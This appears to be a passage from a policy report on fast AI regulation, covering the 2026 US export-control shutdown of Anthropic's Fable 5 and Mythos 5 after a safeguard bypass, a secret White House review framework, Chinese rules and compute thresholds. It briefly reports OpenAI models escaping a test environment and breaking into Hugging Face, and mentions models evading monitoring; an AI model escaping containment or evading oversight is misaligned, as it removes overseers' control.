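That office is small for the job. A Commission official told Soares that the office had 145 staff in July 2026, with 38 in the AI safety team and 34 in the team for regulation and compliance. The Commission has asked for 38 more people to handle enforcement, but hiring them depends on the EU's 2027 budget. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. Until the office grows, a large investigation of two companies will need the same few specialists who are meant to examine each new model.

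## What happened when governments acted within days or weeks?

In June 2026, the US government forced two of the world's most capable AI models off the market three days after their release and allowed them back 18 days later. It used existing export-control law, so it didn't need a new statute or a public rule. In 2023, China took about four months to write rules for a whole industry. Both governments acted much faster than the EU, but the US order was secret and applied to one company, while China published a draft of its rules.

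### A review of up to 30 days

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would give only selected organisations access to a new model, Mythos Preview, because it was so good at hacking. President Trump's administration, which had until then promised to leave AI developers alone, began drafting an executive order on such models.

Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but backed out hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, his former chief adviser on AI, raised concerns. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's summary, the draft gave the government up to 90 days to review a new model, while some in the industry wanted 14. The version Trump signed on 2 June allows up to 30 days. Cloutier and colleagues calculated that leading developers were releasing a model every 51 days on average, so a 90-day review could have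 lasted longer than the average gap between releases.

The signed text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to design the review. The National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency that also protects government networks, runs secret tests of a model's hacking ability, and its director decides whether the model is a "covered frontier model". The tests measure only hacking, so a model that was dangerous only in biology would not qualify. The developer of a covered model can then give the government access for up to 30 days. The government and the developer also choose "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, to receive the model early, so the public may wait longer than 30 days.

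Developers take part voluntarily, and the order expressly rules out using it to create a licensing requirement. According to an essay in Just Security, an online law journal, Trump could not have imposed one without authority from Congress. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used a different law to stop a model already on sale.

### From release to shutdown in three days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, while officials were still designing the review. Both products use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations using it to defend computer systems.

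| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump signs the executive order |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | Commerce bars foreign nationals; Anthropic shuts both models off |
| 26 June | Commerce lets selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The government learned that researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Officials apparently tried persuasion before giving an order. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites a Politico report that the administration had asked Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily and that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, resisted.

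According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It ordered Anthropic, with immediate effect, to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they were, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

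Anthropic and the government spent the next two weeks reviewing the researchers' report. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests) that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocks more harmless programming requests than the old classifier did. On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed more than 100 American companies and federal agencies to use Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. That version came back first, presumably because the government knew who would be using it.

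As the controls ended, Anthropic committed to giving the government early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also committed to quickly reporting serious ways around the safeguards, providing staff and computing power for joint research, and helping develop a common testing standard for the industry. Government testers had already been examining Anthropic's models before release for nearly two years.

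A 30-day pre-release review might have found the weakness in Fable 5 before 9 June, but Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to techniques that exploit such weaknesses. Some techniques will emerge after release however long the review lasts, so a government also needs a way to respond to them.

### A letter to one company

The Commerce Department controls exports of products and technology that have both civilian and military uses. It usually does this by publishing a rule that lists what needs a licence. But it can also send a single company a private letter saying that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Such an "is informed" letter requires no public draft or comment period.

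Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce has often used these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. A broader public rule often follows. The letter to Anthropic was broader than any before it because it applied to every foreign national in the world.

Commerce did not publish the letter, but Bloomberg did on 16 June. The department relied on a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. It also relied on a regulation that lets it require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), accepts that the models'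 reported hacking skills gave Commerce some factual basis for fearing that they might reach those services. But it finds no precedent for using the regulation against foreigners from every country.

### Is access an export?

A deeper legal problem is that using a hosted model may not be an export, because the user only sends questions and gets answers while the model's parameters stay on the company's servers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that giving controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But this applies only if the company "releases" the technology, and Commerce said in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release.

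Commerce had also taken the opposite position on remote access. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, it did not treat the use of cloud software as an export, provided no technology or source code was transferred. Congress is considering a bill that would let the department regulate remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors think the department can't already.

Commerce's best argument is probably distillation, since Anthropic itself has often warned that Chinese laboratories train their models on Claude's answers. If foreign users can extract part of a model's ability by asking it questions, giving them access is a little like exporting the model.

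The Harvard Law Review essay responds by comparing distillation to reconstructing the source code of ordinary software. Companies distribute programs as object code, which a computer can run but a person can hardly read. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it, yet the rules don't treat giving a foreigner object code inside the United States as an export. The essay concludes that access shouldn't count as an export just because it makes distillation possible. The comparison is weaker if distillation is much easier than reconstructing source code, as it may well be.

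Rozenshtein was more sympathetic to the government, calling its legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. He also suggested that a model's individual answers could count as controlled technology if they contained information needed to make a controlled item. In its letter, however, Commerce named the two models and did not mention particular answers.

A legal technology company with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, much sooner than a court would normally decide such a case. An order this short-lived can therefore have its full effect before a judge rules on whether it was lawful.

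### Acting before the evidence is in

The administration said it feared that hostile users would get past the safeguards and misuse the models, but it did not publish its evidence. Anthropic later reported that weaker models already on the market, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could do what Fable 5 had done in the researchers' report. If that is right, the shutdown took away only what attackers could get elsewhere.

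Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion, but others have given it some support. *The Fable Fiasco*, published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, quotes a security researcher who read the findings and thought they showed only ordinary defensive work. According to Anthropic, testers at the Commerce Department's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extremely strong. The government may have had secret evidence against the conclusion.

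A regulator can still be right to act before checking. Suppose there is a probability p that the weakness is serious. Let h be the harm it would then do each day, and c the daily cost of shutting the model down. Keeping the model off while investigators work is worthwhile if:

p × h > c

If p is 5%, the shutdown is justified only if the daily harm from a serious weakness is more than 20 times the daily loss from the shutdown. The length of the investigation doesn't change this threshold, but each extra day adds to the loss if the regulator turns out to be wrong. Comparing Fable 5 with weaker models was a fairly simple test, and officials could probably have asked for it before sending the letter or in the first few days afterwards.

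A narrower order reduces c, so weaker evidence is enough to justify it. The letter to Anthropic was about as broad as an order to one company can be.

### Who lost access

Export-control law distinguishes people by nationality, which had little to do with the danger. As written, the letter would have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5 while cutting off a Canadian hospital. In practice, both lost access because Anthropic couldn't distinguish users by nationality.

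The organisations using Mythos 5 also lost access, although it was Fable 5's safeguards that the researchers had got past. According to an essay from CEPA, a Washington think tank, the shutdown hurt the people defending computer networks and angered Europeans while Chinese competitors gained ground. The American organisations that got Mythos 5 back first were without it for two weeks. They lost roughly a tenth of their head start, because an open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched Mythos 5 on hacking tests about five months after Mythos 5's release. Foreign partners waited longer to regain access.

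*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) argues that the government has no standard way to assess a model's risks and no proportionate remedies, so it falls back on emergency controls and private pressure. A law written for the purpose could let officials take smaller steps, such as ordering a company to block all hacking requests for a week or to limit a model to customers whose identity the company has checked.

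### Rules that nobody could read

Other developers could not tell from the letter what would have kept Fable 5 on the market, or why Commerce had chosen Anthropic. Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Some people suspected that the letter was part of the same quarrel, but Commerce gave no public reasons, so outsiders can neither confirm this nor rule it out.

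Anthropic's response was to propose a scale for judging how serious a way around a model's safeguards is. The scale has four criteria:

- how much the technique lets a user do beyond what existing tools allow
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily other people can find it

A shared scale would let companies predict when officials are likely to step in. Anthropic is developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, so the companies whose products would be judged on it are writing the first draft. Anthropic also wants Congress to set the rules for government involvement through "strong regulation" that applies equally to every frontier developer, with a lasting and transparent process.

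*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, makes a similar proposal. It accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a model temporarily, and suggests that Congress grant this power while requiring disclosure, providing access to the courts and possibly keeping a veto for itself.

These protections need not slow the government down. The DEA's temporary drug listings come with a published finding, 30 days' notice and an expiry date. Thirty days' notice is too long for an AI model that is already on sale. A law on AI could instead let an order take effect immediately, require officials to publish their reasons within a few days, and end the order after a month unless they justified extending it.

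### How the review has worked since June

The next case, OpenAI's GPT-5.6, came before the review framework existed. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), news broke on 25 June that the government had asked OpenAI to hold back the model. The company released it the next day to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model" for releases. The government approved a general launch on 8 July, and OpenAI launched the model on 9 July, 13 days after the limited release.

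Google then gave the government early access to a hacking-related model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, which it announced on 21 July. By then, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

On 4 August the White House showed the framework to a group of AI companies but said it would not publish it. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The order had classified the hacking tests and the threshold for coverage but not the framework itself, as Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) points out.

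Public information about the framework comes from people who attended the meeting or heard about it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that the framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a risk to national security, but that officials had not clearly defined either condition. Developers submit a version that is almost ready for launch, and their own employees have limited access to it while officials from several agencies review it. Limiting employees' access could help with the danger from models that a company uses or tests before release, a danger the EU's AI Act may not cover. But the framework would help only late in development, when the company has already been running the model for some time.

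The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, listed basic questions that remained open, such as which models it covers and whether participating developers may share a model with foreign governments. Lawyers at Ropes & Gray had warned in June that secret criteria would prevent developers from knowing in advance whether a model was covered.

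This secrecy makes it very hard to judge whether the review works. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, first to a limited set of organisations and within days to paying customers. It had earlier slowed the release for more safety testing because the model might reach the "critical" level in its own safety policy, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Outsiders cannot separate the effect of the government's review from that of OpenAI's own rules.

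Critics on the left and right agree that the review is voluntary only in name. The Center for American Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation's essay *What Should Be Done* (2026) both call it de facto licensing. The case of GPT-5.6 supports them, since OpenAI accepted a limit it disliked two weeks after the government shut down a rival's product. Companies have reason to join even without that example. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, note that the order has no penalty for staying out, but that developers who do so may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts.

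Informal approval has so far been quick. GPT-5.6 received it in under two weeks, whereas New Zealand's statutory system for approving psychoactive drugs never approved any. But a company that officials turned down would have no published standard to cite in an appeal, and an administration could favour one developer over another without anyone noticing.

### China's four-month rules

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published rules on AI-generated content on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. The rules covered what the regulator called "deep synthesis" and required services to label synthetic content. In *"The Chicken Or The Egg" Of AI Regulation*, Neuillé (2025) thinks they became obsolete almost at once because they were written for a technology that few people used.

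The regulator published a new draft, this time on "generative AI", in April 2023. It took comments for about a month, and the final rules came into force on 15 August, four months after the draft and eight and a half months after ChatGPT's launch. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began 32 months after that launch.

The regulator could move this fast because it didn't need a vote in a legislature and already had rules to build on. It also called the new rules "interim", which made it easier to issue them before it was sure they were right. The comment period had some effect, since the final version exempted research and products that companies do not offer to the Chinese public.

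The rules also came before most Chinese people had a domestic chatbot to use, so regulation partly preceded adoption. Baidu, one of the country's largest internet companies, opened its chatbot Ernie to the general public only on 31 August 2023, after the government had approved it. The drawbacks were that the public had to wait for products that already worked, and that the regulator could use the rules for censorship, because they also govern the political content of a chatbot's answers.

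Neuillé's example gives only limited reason to avoid regulating quickly. The 2022 rules missed the product that mattered most, much as the first draft of the EU's AI Act did, but the Chinese regulator corrected its mistake within nine months. Its requirement to label synthetic content was not a mistake, and the EU later adopted a similar one.

In October 2026, China again acted before finishing its rules, this time on exports. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026) reports a draft list of 23 AI technologies that would need export licences, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026) explains that exporters must register the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect. This lets the government learn who is exporting what while it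 decides which exports to restrict. If it later drops a technology from the list, exporters will have lost much less than they would have under a ban.

The Chinese draft would control the deployment of a restricted model on servers abroad, but not foreigners' use of it through a website, app or programming interface. The American letter to Anthropic was aimed at that kind of use. Chinese developers can see from the draft that they could keep their foreign customers, whereas Anthropic learned on a Friday evening that it would lose its own.

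### Why the order would not work on published weights

Commerce could stop Fable 5 with one letter because every question to the model passed through servers that Anthropic controlled or could cut off. When the company disabled access, no user had a copy to run instead. The shutdown was also easy to reverse, since Anthropic only had to restore access.

With an open-weight model, the government would have nobody to send an equivalent letter to, because the developer cannot disable other people's copies. It also couldn't impose a new classifier like the one that brought Fable 5 back, because users can bypass built-in safeguards (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, *Beyond the Binary*, 2025).

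Export law is also weakest where a model's weights are already public. Private weights are the clearest case of controlled technology, because anyone who receives them has the whole model. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule on the export of certain closed weights, but, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes, it left out models whose weights were public. Export regulations in general also contain an exception for widely available software. In May 2025 Trump's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the January rule.

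The US government could still issue an order before a model's weights are published, while one company holds the only copies. The August framework reportedly misses this opportunity because it excludes open-weight models. A company that plans to publish its weights may therefore face less scrutiny than one that keeps its model on its own servers, even though publication cannot be undone. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues against banning open models, but also against exempting them from requirements to reduce risk.

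The most capable open-weight models come from China. American officials cannot give orders to developers there, but they can pressure companies that host or use the models. Lawfare, a national security publication, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has called sanctions an option, and that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations have signed a letter against broad restrictions. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) concludes that controls can still work after publication, but only at the right points in the supply chain. Hosting companies are one such point, though rules for American hosts would not affect a criminal group that rented servers in a country without such rules.

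The Chinese government could stop a Chinese developer from publishing a model, but its October draft gives little sign that it wants to. The draft exempts technology that is already public and offers simplified licences for open-source exports. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro a few weeks after the draft appeared.

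## Which rules are built to change with the technology?

An emergency order is fast, but other developers can't tell from it what the next order will require. Legislators can instead use planned adaptation, which means writing into a rule from the start when and on what evidence officials will revise it. This shortens the response time because legislators make some of the decisions before the problem appears.

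The term "planned adaptation" comes from *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* by McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), who looked for examples in American regulation. They counted a programme only if officials had committed in advance to re-examining the policy from scratch and someone made a systematic effort to gather new facts for them to use.

For decades, American presidents of both parties had asked agencies to review their existing rules. Jimmy Carter ordered periodic reviews in 1978, Ronald Reagan issued a similar order in 1981, and George H. W. Bush gave agencies 90 days to review all their rules in 1992. Only Bush's review left a public record of what the agencies did, and a senior Republican adviser later found it hard to name specific changes that resulted.

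McCray and colleagues found 32 initiatives that looked promising, of which five qualified. More than half dropped out because nobody could confirm that they had happened or had changed anything of substance, including six promises to review rules every two, three or five years. Some agencies changed rules without studying their effects. The highway safety agency published a series of studies of its past rules, but its staff knew of no case in which a study had led to a change.

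The survey was informal and may have missed programmes, but three of the five that qualified were among the most important in the country. Those three covered air pollution, aircraft safety and medicines. The other two covered nutrition standards for people and for animals.

### How the air-quality reviews work

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets national limits for six common air pollutants, and Congress requires it to review each limit every five years. A review has three steps:

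1. The agency's research staff compile the evidence on how the pollutant affects health.
2. An independent committee of scientists checks that the compilation is accurate and up to date.
3. The agency's policy officials consider whether the evidence justifies a different limit, and the head of the agency decides.

The reviews changed both the limits and what the agency measured. Early rules on airborne particles targeted visible smoke and counted particles of all sizes. Studies then showed that smaller particles were more strongly linked to disease, so the agency switched to particles under 10 micrometres across and later added a limit for those under 2.5. Congress had paid for a ten-year research programme to inform the coming reviews, so the agency didn't have to wait for useful studies to appear.

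These revisions mattered a great deal. McCray and colleagues cite estimates that air-pollution rules produced about three quarters of the measurable benefits of all federal regulation, and that reducing particles accounted for 90% of those benefits, or about two thirds of the total. Such estimates are very uncertain.

The EPA often missed the five-year deadline, and it began several reviews only after opponents sued and a court ordered it to. Even if every review were on time, a five-year cycle would be far too slow for frontier AI. A problem can appear at any point in a cycle, so the average wait for the next review is half the interval. That is 30 months for a five-year cycle and six months for an annual one, and even six months is longer than a five-month open-weight lag. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, recommends quarterly or half-yearly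 reviews for public bodies that use AI. Quarterly reviews would cut the average wait to six weeks, but Xavier has not tested the proposal, and few agencies could repeat the EPA's three steps four times a year.

Aviation may be a better model for AI because accidents trigger its reviews, rather than a fixed schedule. The National Transportation Safety Board keeps teams ready to investigate every civil aviation accident. By 2010 the board had issued more than 10,000 recommendations across all forms of transport, and the responsible authorities had adopted over 80% of them. Congress made it fully independent in 1975, after cargo doors failed on DC-10 airliners and critics accused the aviation regulator of resisting the board's advice. No comparable body investigates AI incidents. After OpenAI's models escaped from their test environment in July 2026, the EU's AI Office took about three months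 to send formal questions.

### Expiry dates and delegated powers

If officials skip a scheduled review, the old rule stays in force, but a rule with an expiry date lapses unless somebody acts to keep it. An expiry date can also speed up the first decision, since legislators may accept a temporary measure they would reject as permanent. However, a useful rule could lapse while a legislature is busy, or renewal could become routine, as it did with the American ban on fentanyl-related drugs.

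Legislators can also let an agency amend parts of a law through secondary rules, without a new statute. The European Commission can change the AI Act's list of high-risk uses and its compute threshold this way, and the change takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within a few months. The Commission can't add a banned practice, so the ban on sexual images had to go through the full legislative process. Delegated powers let an agency change a rule faster, but they don't help it notice sooner that the rule needs changing, and the agency may not use them. They also give political choices to unelected officials, so legislatures usually limit them to lists and numbers.

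*SB 1047*, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required a state agency to update the definition of a covered model every year by regulation. Under SB 53, the law that replaced it, the Department of Technology reviews the definitions every year but can only send recommendations to the legislature, according to the text on CounselStack. An ordinary California statute takes effect on the 1 January after it passes, so a recommendation delivered on 1 January 2027 would normally not change the law before 2028.

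### Sandboxes

In a regulatory sandbox, a company tests a product under a regulator's supervision while the regulator relaxes some rules or promises not to fine the company for honest mistakes. Britain's financial regulator opened an influential early sandbox in 2016. The EU's AI Act requires member countries to provide sandboxes for AI. A company that follows the agreed plan in good faith cannot be fined under the Act, but it is still liable for damage it causes others.

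Sandboxes help regulators and companies learn faster. The regulator sees a product before most customers do, and the company learns how the law applies to it. Sandboxes suit a hospital tool that a few clinics can try for six months. But companies volunteer for them, so the regulator mostly sees companies with little to hide. A trial with a few hundred users also reveals little about what happens with a hundred million. And a sandbox can't contain an open-weight model, because the trial effectively ends when the developer publishes the weights.

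### Triggers

A trigger imposes a duty when a measured event occurs, such as a model exceeding a set test score or a company reporting a certain kind of accident. In Xavier's general version, specified capabilities, incidents or signs of misuse automatically lead to stricter access controls, independent review or suspension. In *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, Liu (2026) proposes triggers for robots that use general AI models, so that official statistics on where companies deploy these robots lead to action.

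Many AI companies already use their own triggers. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025. These frameworks typically describe which safeguards the company will add if a model reaches a given level of capability. They are easier to change than a legal trigger would be, because the company can rewrite them itself.

Triggers can be the fastest of these devices because legislators make all the decisions in advance. They fail when the measured quantity stops tracking the danger. This failure is easy to miss, because a trigger that no longer works looks the same as one that has no reason to fire. A review at least gives someone an occasion to notice that a rule has gone wrong.

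### Why legislators chose computing power

The best-known trigger in AI law is the compute threshold, which imposes a duty when training a model takes more than a set number of arithmetic operations. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25 operations. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that this count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which software rewards a model for good results on practice tasks.

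A developer can estimate the figure before training starts. For a standard language model, the usual approximation is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training text

A model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10^25 operations. It would be over the EU's line and well under California's. (In models that use only some of their parameters for each token, only the active ones count.)

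SB 53's review clause suggests what legislators wanted from a threshold. Under Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, the Department of Technology must aim for definitions that are simple to apply, that outsiders can verify, and that let developers know before training whether the law covers them. Computing power does well on all three. Training at this scale takes thousands of specialised chips for weeks, so suppliers and data-centre owners can corroborate a developer's figure. Legislators also assumed that more computing meant more capability, which was broadly true when they drafted these laws.

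In October 2025, Orrick warned that cheaper computing and continued investment would push more models over the threshold, possibly bringing in developers that legislators had not meant to cover.

### Frontier models below the line

By December 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) had disclosed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations, in many cases considerably fewer. Some of these models had advanced the frontier. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, an Anthropic researcher confirmed that the count includes training after the initial stage, as the count in SB 53 does.

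Those models are therefore not frontier models under California law, however capable they are. National Law Review describes a duty to publish a transparency report when releasing a new frontier model, and this duty doesn't apply to models below the threshold. Anthropic is probably still covered, since its largest models may well exceed 10^26 operations, as one participant in the LessWrong discussion pointed out. The law would not apply at all to a company that built only models below the threshold.

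Kaplan's main explanation is algorithmic progress, which gives developers more capability from each operation. The effect on a fixed threshold is easy to calculate. If the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years:

computing needed = original computing × g^(−t)

Suppose the number of operations needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year (g = 6). A capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year, and will drop below the EU's threshold of 10^25 in just over 15 months. If California had set its threshold at 10^25 instead of 10^26, it would have covered the same capability for only those 15 months longer. To keep covering it, a regulator would have to lower the threshold sixfold every year, and just before each annual review the threshold would be six times too high.

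The other explanation is that developers now use more computing when a model answers. Each token a model writes takes about two operations per parameter, so a model that reasons for 50,000 tokens before answering uses roughly 100 times as much computing as one that writes 500, and may solve much harder problems. None of this computing counts towards a training threshold, because training is already over. Xavier concludes that rules tied only to the scale of training are likely to be incomplete.

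Lowering the compute threshold would extend the rules to new developers, eventually including universities and small firms, whereas the EPA could tighten the particle limit without changing who had to obey it. The wider coverage is harmless if the aim is to cover every model above a fixed level of danger, but a mistake if the aim is to cover the few companies at the frontier, which is SB 53's stated purpose. A single threshold can't serve both aims for long, because the first requires it to fall and the second probably requires it to rise.

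The dispute over a proposed American threshold shows how little people agree even on where the frontier lies. On 30 November 2026 David Sacks objected that a threshold of 10^25 operations would raise costs for smaller developers and help the richest laboratories. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports the argument that leading models use about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold. In Kaplan's figures, which appeared four days later, the gap was less than tenfold for most of the year's Claude models.

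The EU's version makes such errors easier to correct because its threshold creates only a presumption of systemic risk. A developer can argue that a model above the threshold poses no such risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it, taking into account factors such as benchmark results and the number of users. But designation is much slower than an automatic trigger because staff have to notice the model and make the case.

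### What could replace it

Capability tests and perplexity do worse than computing power on the qualities that California asked for. Revenue and spending do about as well but have a different weakness:

| Trigger | Known before training? | Can outsiders check it? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes | Largely | Loses its link to capability |
| Capability tests | No | Yes, with access to the model | Models outgrow or recognise tests |
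| Revenue or spending | Yes | Largely | Says little about danger |
| Perplexity | Roughly | Not easily | Ignores later training |

Capability tests come closest to measuring what regulators care about. The White House review already uses the NSA's hacking tests to decide which models it covers. But a developer can't run the test until the model exists, and by then employees may be using it, or it may already have escaped from a test environment. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that specialises in such evaluations, also report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. A government agency with less experience would probably find it harder still.

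Company size is much easier to determine. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, as the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* sets out. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee had added a $100 million threshold to an earlier version to avoid overburdening start-ups. Michigan's House Bill 4668 has no computing threshold. It would cover any developer that spent at least $100 million over the past year, if a single model had cost it $5 million or more, according to the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*.

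These figures show who can afford to comply, which a law can legitimately consider, but they are poor guides to danger. A well-funded start-up with almost no revenue may have a very capable model, and a retailer with enormous revenue may have trained a harmless one. Spending thresholds also become outdated, as compute thresholds do, because better algorithms make a given capability cheaper to build.

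OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text after its initial training. If pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, then over N tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Under Pachocki's proposal, laboratories would adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts tokens, and a lower score is better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one fifth would have a perplexity of 5, as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens.

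One clear advantage of perplexity over computing power is that it reflects better algorithms as well as bigger training runs. Kaplan calls the underlying measure an excellent research tool but objects to building limits on it because it takes no account of reinforcement learning, which now supplies much of a model's skill. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives his examples. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet predicted text almost equally well but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. Of OpenAI's models, GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149.

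The comparison between Anthropic's and OpenAI's models is rough, because the companies measure prediction on different texts and the capability scores come from different test settings. The three Sonnet models are better evidence, and a limit on perplexity would have treated them as equals. Such a limit could also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks might make models harder to align. Perplexity can also improve faster without a matching acceleration in capability. METR estimates that this has happened at OpenAI since the start of 2026, with perplexity improving four to ten times faster than in 2022–2025, and researchers don't agree on why.

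Anthropic would rather combine several measures: what the finished model can do, whether it can evade monitoring, and how much of the work of building new models is done by AI. Independent evaluators inside the companies would check them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds another measure, how a company divides its computing power among different kinds of work. Such a combination would be hard to game but also hard to write into law, because a developer could not know in advance whether the law covered it and outsiders would depend on the company for access.

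Computing power is therefore still useful as a first filter, if it isn't the only one. Regulators could require developers above a low computing threshold to run capability tests and report the results, which would cost a large developer little. They could then use the results to decide which developers should have heavier duties. The EPA's switch from smoke to fine particles is a reasonable precedent, although the agency had decades to make that change.

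### Laws that collect evidence

If nobody yet knows the right trigger, a legislature can start by requiring information. SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, mostly does this. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes it as a way out of the evidence dilemma, in which companies choose and disclose their own safety practices, the government checks the claims, and later laws draw on what everyone has learned.

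Most of the law's duties have applied since January 2026. Large frontier developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, defined as those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The bill prescribes no particular standard for these practices, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to LexBlog.

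Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and legislators then amended it to follow California's law more closely. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office in the state's financial regulator that will publish annual reports. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it has no results yet. Illinois has also enacted a similar law, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three states' laws.

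| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025 |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | 72 hours |
| Regular reports | Yearly, from January 2027 | Yearly |

SB 53 did not apply in its first large test, when OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both SB 1047 and SB 53, called that a mistake. The break-in caused nothing close to 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and a law written for catastrophes can easily leave out near misses, which aviation investigators examine because studying them helps prevent catastrophes.

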